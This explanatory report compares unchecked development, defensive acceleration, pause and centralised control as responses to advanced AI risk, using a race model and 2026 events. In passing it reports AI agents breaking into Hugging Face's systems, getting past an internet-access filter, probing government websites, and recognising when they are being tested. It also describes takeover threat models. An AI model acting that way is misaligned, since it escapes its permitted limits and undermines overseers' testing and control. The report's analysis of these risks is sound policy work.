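# Defensive Acceleration, Pause, Centralised Control or Unchecked Development: Comparing Strategies for the Risks of Advanced AI

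## The risks, the four strategies and what divides them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) here means AI models that match or exceed skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work, and the still more capable models that companies hope to build next. Governments, companies and researchers disagree over four broad strategies for handling its dangers. Unchecked development lets competition set the pace of AI development, with little or no binding restriction. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, speeds up work on technologies that protect people without giving any one body control over them. A pause stops the development of more capable systems for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Centralised control puts one national or international body in charge of developing the most capable systems, or of permitting their development.

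### Basic terms, and where things stand in December 2026

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples. During training, developers adjust the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. Both training and running a model take computing power, or compute. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

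Two further terms concern AI that does not yet exist. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In the full form of this process, a model would design and develop its successor without human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it had not reached that point.

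AI models already do part of the work of AI research. The research group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), though people remain central to the research. Heads of the leading companies now call for pacing, which means slowing capability growth without stopping it.

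### Four kinds of harm

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to break into computers, run frauds or make weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

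Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer correct or stop them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two routes to it. In one, a superintelligent system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. In the other, people gradually hand economic and political functions to AI until they can take little back. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests behind such a judgement less reliable. That problem has since grown. In a podcast episode on slowing AI down, Rodriguez (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. The testers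 told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe.

Even AI that obeys its operators could concentrate power, because a company, a government or a small group inside either could use it against everyone else. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Amadori and colleagues argue that once AI does most AI research, the leader's models would improve fastest, so even a small lead would widen. The leader would then use that lead to produce weapons, cyberattacks and industrial output that rivals could not match. AI surveillance could make the resulting regime very hard to remove. This outcome is called lock-in, a state of the world that becomes practically impossible to change.

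The same reasoning could lead to war. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to strike while it still can, even if that expectation is wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States and its allies to win the race, worries about last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the leader.

Not everyone accepts the more extreme of these forecasts. Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning military power or threatening human survival. People who hold this view still worry about mass manipulation and concentrated wealth, but they have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt. (Andrea Miotti, one of Amadori's three co-authors, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.)

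### The four strategies

Under unchecked development, companies build and release models as fast as competition drives them, and society deals with problems as they appear. In the best-known case for this strategy, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) trusts free markets over centralised systems. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes online as Beff Jezos, speaks for a related movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc). On this view, the worst harm is progress that comes late or never comes. Andreessen writes, "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Something close to this strategy is already in place, since companies today largely decide for themselves when to slow down.

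Supporters of defensive acceleration agree that delay does harm, but they don't think all technology should be accelerated equally. They would put money and talent first into protection, such as tools that repair software, early warning of disease outbreaks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the strategy in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), where the "d" in its abbreviation, d/acc, can also stand for decentralised or differential. He fears destructive technology, but he is at least as wary of the usual remedy, which is to rely on a central authority for protection. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint about plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

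A pause would stop developers from training anything more capable than today's models. Existing models would stay available, and Rodriguez notes that people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as before. The best-known advocates of a long halt are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and in their worst case it kills everyone. METR's findings have made this worry more pressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reckons that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he names stopping the laboratories as one way to avoid it. He allows that this is weak evidence for a date, because the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks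 could appear.

Centralised control can be national or international. In the national form, a government takes charge of the most capable development, usually to stay ahead of a rival. Its most prominent advocate, Aschenbrenner, foresees a US government project. Once the US had plainly won the race, it would offer China and others shared benefits and non-interference in return for a ban on the spread of superintelligence. In the international form, states build or license frontier AI together so that none has to race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the limiting case is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. For supporters of either form, the worst outcome is that dangerous AI ends up in many hands, or reaches the wrong hands first.

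Pacing lies between unchecked development and a pause. A regulator might set safety checkpoints that a model has to pass before its developer may go further, or might cap the compute for each training run and raise the cap slowly. Pacing can amount to a pause in practice, for example if no company can pass a checkpoint for three years. The leading advocate of pacing is Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who calls an outright stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

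Many people combine parts of different strategies. Amodei, for example, draws on three. He wants to slow frontier AI development, keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and use AI to defend against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

### A model that finds flaws

One case will serve to compare the strategies throughout. A company finishes training a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, cheaply and in large numbers. A serious flaw is one that lets an intruder take over a machine or steal what is on it. The same search result helps a software maker to write a repair, or patch, and helps a criminal to break in before users install it. In the month that follows:

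- Under unchecked development, the company sells access with whatever safeguards it chooses, and its competitors hurry to match the model. Software makers and criminals both try to get the most out of it.
- Under defensive acceleration, the people who maintain important software get the model first, along with money and staff to repair what it finds. Developers then spread the repair tools widely.
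- Under a pause, no company may train a more capable successor. The existing model can stay in use, so the flaws it finds still need patching.
- Under centralised control, one authority takes charge of the model and decides who may use it. It also decides which flaws to disclose, and it could keep some for its own spies.

Pacing would allow the release after outside tests but would delay using the model to improve the next generation. Amodei proposes that a company wait about 60 to 90 days before doing so with a much more capable model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

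The case is close to real events. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to a small group of partners because it was so effective at finding flaws (International Business Times, *'Patchpocalypse'*, 2026). The company made this choice without any legal requirement, and it resembled the defensive strategy. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. A security researcher cited in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) put the number known to have been exploited in the real world at 1,363. That much smaller figure is somewhat reassuring, though it excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

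### Three questions that divide the strategies

Whether defence can keep up with attack depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. In the flaw-finding case both sides pay the same for the search, but the defender also has to write the patch, test it and install it on every machine, while the attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Time can make up for that disadvantage. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to almost anyone. If patches take four months to reach most machines, defenders finish in time with a buffer of a year but not with one of six weeks. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity, and cite one study of biology that finds attackers already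 have the advantage. The balance may well differ between fields. It also changes if the attacker is an uncontrolled superintelligence, because extra spending on defence may then not improve safety at all.

Limiting a dangerous model to fewer holders reduces the number of people who can misuse it but gives each holder more power. Supporters of defensive acceleration and centralised control disagree over this trade-off even when they agree about the danger. Unchecked development can also concentrate power, because one developer may win the competition.

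One point of disagreement is which mistakes people can correct. When a choice may turn out to be wrong, keeping the alternatives open until more is known has what economists call option value. A government can lift a pause, but no one can take back published model weights. Yet every camp can point to something irreversible. Patients may die waiting for a drug that a pause delays, and a country that halts alone may not regain its lead.

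The table gives the answers on which each strategy leans. Individual advocates depart from them.

| Strategy | Can defence keep up with attack? | Who gains power? | Which errors can people correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked development | Yes; customers pay for protection and companies supply it | Competing companies and their users, with rivalry as the check | Most faults in products; not the deaths that delay causes |
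| Defensive acceleration | Yes, if protection gets a deliberate head start | Many people and institutions, with no single guardian | Most failures that good defences contain; not rule by a small group |
| Pause | Not against superintelligence, and perhaps not in time against lesser threats | No new AI leader during the halt, though its enforcers gain authority | A halt that lasts too long; not loss of control |
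| Centralised control | Not while many actors can build dangerous models | The central body, which others must then hold to account | The body's own mistakes, while outside checks on it work; not the spread of dangerous AI |

Someone who thinks that defence can keep up and that most errors are correctable has little reason to look beyond unchecked development and defensive acceleration. The choice between those two depends on whether protection will arrive without a deliberate push. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will: the benefits of resilience spread across all of society, so each company or agency tends to invest too little in it. Someone who expects defence to fail, with irreversible results, is left with a pause or centralised control. That choice depends largely on whether an authority strong enough to hold the technology would be safer than a world that agrees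 to do without it for a time.

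## Unchecked development and the limits of voluntary restraint

### The case for market speed

Supporters of unchecked development start from the harm that AI could prevent. Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could reduce. He calls a death that a forbidden AI would have prevented "a form of murder". The phrase is extreme, but regulators do have a reason to err towards delay, because everyone can see the victims of a harmful product they approve, while nobody can name the people whom a blocked product would have saved. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, whose failure to spread he blames on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that developers must show a technology to be safe before anyone uses it. He doesn't estimate how many deaths a delay to AI would cause, which would depend on how quickly AI research turns into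 working treatments.

He also expects competition to spread power. He argues that markets prevent monopolies and cartels because sellers who treat customers badly lose them to rivals. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the economic value it produces. But a company could pass nearly all of that value to its customers and still hold a model that no one else can match.

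The same customers are supposed to find the model's faults. Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that useful knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can collect it. By this reasoning, thousands of software makers using the flaw-finding model will learn more about its strengths and failures than the company's testers or a regulator could learn in advance, and the company will have to fix the failures or lose sales. This works well when the buyer suffers the harm. But if a criminal uses the model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital may never have been a customer, so its loss won't reduce sales unless a court holds the company liable or the theft brings bad publicity.

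Andreessen's argument about regulation is the easiest to test against events. He compares AI regulation with Prohibition in the United States, which was supported by "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol did harm, and "bootleggers", who would profit from illegal sales (Fortune, 2023). He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and that the results are "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A large AI company can pay for licences and audits that would ruin a start-up. Andreessen could himself profit from the absence of rules, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in start-ups, though this doesn't refute his argument.

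All of this assumes that AI remains a tool. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) describes AI as something that people own and control, like any other technology. His manifesto also predicts an intelligence "takeoff" and says that people will always be the masters of technology, but it doesn't explain how they would control models far more capable than themselves.

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) go further and doubt that anyone can choose the speed. The movement's founding notes of 2022 argue from thermodynamics that physics favours systems that get better at capturing and using energy, including civilisations and markets. Verdon, who runs the computing company Extropic, defended the movement against Buterin in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast debate first aired in March. The organisers summed up Verdon's side as the view that progress is the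 only path forward, and Buterin's as a call to accelerate carefully or risk losing control. The central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. If nobody can, a company that slows down changes only who is in front. The conduct of companies and governments is better evidence on this question than thermodynamics, because a tendency over centuries doesn't determine whether a particular model appears this year or in five years.

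### The position of the US government

In 2026 the US administration mostly sided with Andreessen. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, even as leading executives urged caution. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

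According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order issued the same day directed government bodies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The government's term therefore covers today's AI as well as the future systems that researchers call superintelligence.

The administration's reasons overlap with Andreessen's. He argues that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals, and the White House, in its statement on the accord, celebrates American leadership and a "culture of innovation". The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn their promises into law. For now, the policy relies on companies to hold back when a model is dangerous, even if that lets a competitor overtake them.

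### Why less caution can win

The main reason for doubt comes from a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

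A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and when it is large, a team gains very little by skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team considers reducing its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

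*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, no team cuts at all. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

Two bitter rivals with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 would each choose *s* = 1/2, and half of all races between them would end in disaster. If both kept full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But starting from full safety, a team that cuts safety slightly gains twice as much as it loses. Neither team is reckless or mistaken about the danger, and both would prefer the safe outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

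The risk of disaster is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be cautious, while weak ones take more risk. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, and it will do so if it values that riskier victory more than the leader's success. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

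The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Enmity and number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, five teams | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own, though it is still safest for them to know neither.

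In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. That seems much less true in 2026. Companies publish test scores and release new models every few months, so each has a fair idea of where the others stand.

### What the model assumes

The percentages depend on simplifying assumptions, such as equal enmity between all teams and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, so they are not forecasts. Three other assumptions matter more for the dispute over unchecked development.

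In the model, the first team to cross a finishing line takes the prize. Andreessen would reject this, because he describes markets as an "infinite game" with no final winner, in which a company that comes second this year can win the next round and a company that causes harm has to live with its reputation. Recursive self-improvement would make the real contest more like the model, because a small lead might then decide everything that follows. If progress stays gradual and rivals keep catching up, Andreessen's description fits better. I think most of the disagreement about the model comes down to which of these people expect.

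Safety is also a pure cost in the model. In practice, some safety work improves the product, since few customers want an AI agent that ignores instructions or breaks into other people's computers. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to be careful, but it is weaker for dangers that customers can't see or that fall on other people.

Finally, the only bad outcomes in the model are a disaster and a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should merge, build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that researchers should prefer approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Merging reduces the pressure to cut corners, but it also leaves fewer organisations in control of a very powerful technology. The model does not count this as a harm, so an accelerationist can accept the mathematics and still prefer five competitors to one.

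### Pledges and pauses

Two of the leading companies have made their own safety rules depend partly on their competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the case in which every team knows all capabilities and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

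The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause with a similar effect. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. Before doing so, it promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or removed.

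Both provisions have a reasonable defence, because if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may end up with the most capable model. But every company can regard itself as the careful one, in which case none of them stops.

OpenAI acted more cautiously in 2026 than its clause might suggest. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

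A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

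Accelerationists can fairly cite some of this as support. No law forced OpenAI to stop, and giving up a product launch costs money. Anthropic also chose to limit its release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Mynavi News reported that it later chose to delay the first stage of training for its next model by more than six weeks. Individual companies repeatedly changed their own pace during the year, which makes the e/acc suggestion that nobody can steer the technology look weak. These decisions also count against the simplest reading of the race model, in which teams cut safety whenever doing so improves their chance of winning.

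This record is weaker evidence that companies will slow down when it matters most. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped their limits, so they show a company reacting to failures it could see and survive. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The known delays are short. A company with a lead of a few months can stop for two weeks and still be ahead, as the model predicts for a leader with some room to spare. Staying stopped while a rival overtakes would be a harder test, and so far no company on record has come close to doing that.

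Company heads' calls for pacing are harder to interpret. The race model explains them as an attempt to escape a contest that no company can leave on its own. Andreessen's theory would treat them as bootlegging by market leaders who want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first explanation better, since a bootlegger would want others to bear the burden. The details of any law would be better evidence. A costly licence for every developer would confirm Andreessen's suspicion, but rules that apply only above a very high level of compute would barely affect start-ups.

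### The White House Accord

The accord of September 2026 is the most explicit attempt so far to make voluntary restraint work across the industry. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

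- It monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

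Outside assessment is an improvement on companies assessing themselves. But Business Standard notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards. None of the four layers includes a result that would oblige a company to stop training or withhold a model.

In the race model, if every team had to keep the same minimum level of safety, none could gain by going below it, and capability alone would decide the winner. In the earlier example with two bitter rivals, a binding minimum would leave both better off. A voluntary minimum doesn't remove the incentive to cut safety, so each company needs some way to know that the others are complying. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of the audited company's own board. The four commitments, as quoted by The Western Journal, do not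 require the company to show those findings to its competitors, the government or the public.

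## Defensive acceleration: building protection before the threat spreads

Supporters of defensive acceleration assume that dangerous capabilities will spread sooner or later, so they try to have protection in use first. This strategy does not rely on every company holding back.

### From Bostrom to Buterin

Bostrom proposed an early version of this idea, "differential technological development", in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence which technologies came first. He argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to attack.

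Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. In the flaw-finding case, a safety technology would change the model itself, perhaps by making it refuse to write attack code. A defensive technology, such as an automatic patching tool, would protect potential victims. A substitute would provide much the same benefit with less danger. A programming language that rules out common flaws might be a substitute, because software written in it would need less searching for flaws.

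Buterin acknowledges this origin in *My techno-optimism*. Bostrom wanted to delay dangerous technology as well as speed up protection, but in 2023 Buterin said little about delay and added that protection should not depend on a central authority.

He also argued, against effective accelerationists, that people can steer technology. His evidence is mostly environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved after decades of deliberate support for research. These are good examples of steering, but in both cases people responded to damage they could already measure. Defensive acceleration is harder because the protection has to be ready before the damage occurs.

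### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts protective technology by what it protects:

- Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks sturdy infrastructure is more neglected. Starlink's satellite internet kept Ukraine connected during the war. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so tools that help people live without long supply chains would also count.
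- Biological defence includes air filters, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that many countries can make for themselves.
- Cyber defence protects computers and data. A web browser, for example, runs an application in a "sandbox", a closed-off area from which it can't read the other files on the machine.
- Informational defence helps people judge what is true. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum have approved.

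Buterin separates the last two by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nobody disputes that a thief who empties someone's account is the attacker, but people often disagree about which side of a political argument is spreading falsehoods. A central body that settled such disputes would have a great deal of power, which is partly why he prefers Community Notes to an official fact-checker.

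### Why he wants protection without a guardian

Buterin first argues that free government is easier to sustain where defence is easy. Switzerland gives much of its power to its provinces and settles major questions by referendum, and he attributes its survival partly to mountains that are hard to invade. People on the open Eurasian steppe had no such protection. Where attack is easy, he expects either war followed by rule of the strongest, or a protector who never gives up power. One country's geography is weak evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning also applies to software. If computers are hard to break into, governments have less reason to watch everyone who might be a hacker.

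Buterin also thinks that central authorities can be a source of danger. His main example in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), a follow-up to the first essay, is Covid. He writes that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first claim remains disputed, and the second supports his point better because the WHO's error misled everyone who relied on it.

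AI makes this worry more serious. Older dictatorships needed thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse an order. Buterin fears that AI could let a board of five people control a country.

His own polls suggest that many people share this distrust. He asked followers on several platforms whether they would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see everyone's AI delayed by ten years. The monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. A majority preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The samples were small and self-selected. The results also support a pause at least as much as they support Buterin's position, because he did not offer defensive acceleration as an option.

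### A race in time

Defensive acceleration works only if protection is in place before the adaptation buffer runs out. In practice, the buffer runs out when an open-weight model matches the closed models that first had the capability. Before then, defenders have to get access to the capability, use it to build protection, and persuade people to adopt that protection.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends making the most of this buffer. She considers this approach more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to permanently keep the capability from people who would misuse it. The buffer's value depends on its length, which researchers estimate by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

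The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general capability index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used this index to compare the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier closed models. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient on open models, which count as having caught up if they win in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. When the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

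The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills directly, using 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks. One simulation was a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the strongest open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, adds a later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor.

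| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber capability index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

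Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on the short tasks about four months later, in June. Suppose a software maker starts using Opus 4.6 on the day of its release. It needs one month to find and repair the worst flaws and four more to get the patches onto most customers' machines (both durations are invented). It finishes around 5 July, after GLM-5.2 is available. If the maker had received Opus 4.6 two months early, on 5 December, it would have finished around 5 May, about a month before GLM-5.2 became available. Getting customers to install the patches in two months instead of four would have had the same effect.

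The answer changes if attackers need a model that can carry out a long attack by itself. On long attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025. A maker that began work then would have finished in late April, even without early access. So the same open model can arrive too early for defenders in one respect but still leave them enough time to prepare for long attacks.

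### How far to trust the measured buffer

There are good reasons to think the true gap is larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

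The two government institutes later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks. AISI had already warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Estimates of the lag based on steady progress may therefore understate how long open models will take to match a sudden advance.

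Other evidence suggests a shorter buffer. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They are also cheap. One long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models ordinary buyers can run at home, the widest form of access, matched frontier performance within a year or less.

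Defenders who can patch quickly can plan around a buffer of four to seven months, but that isn't long enough to replace hospital equipment or rewrite old banking software.

### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a model before everyone else is the most direct way to use the buffer. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected partners. According to a third-party summary of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, 2026), the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning flaws into working attacks. Its effect on finding flaws was harder to judge, because Glasswing's partners disclosed many more flaws than before but spending on the search also rose sharply. With the same spending, they might have found many of the same flaws using an older model.

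Whether funding or the model contributed more to finding the flaws matters for policy, though it may not matter much for protection. If funding contributed more, governments could achieve a lot by paying people to search with existing tools, without asking any company to withhold a release.

Early access also conflicts with Buterin's wish for protection without a central guardian, because the company sharing the model decides who counts as a defender. It would readily choose a large software firm but could easily overlook a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

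By June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were telling organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning as an admission that nobody can limit these capabilities to well-meaning users any longer. On this view, early access provides some time, and after that the outcome depends on how well society copes.

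### Living with capabilities that have spread

Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define a related aim, adaptation, as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Adaptation therefore takes the capability and its spread as fixed and covers other ways to reduce the harm. They favour this approach because controlling every developer becomes less feasible as more of them learn to build advanced AI, and because restrictions block good uses along with bad ones.

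They divide adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. In the flaw-finding case, police who catch criminal gangs make attacks less common, and patches stop attempted attacks. If an attack succeeds anyway, a hospital with offline backups can restore its records within days instead of paying a ransom. Backups work even against attacks that nobody foresaw, and they keep working after the buffer has run out.

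Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also argue that defences against misuse often work best outside the model. A model asked to write a polite business email has no information about whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender and the links.

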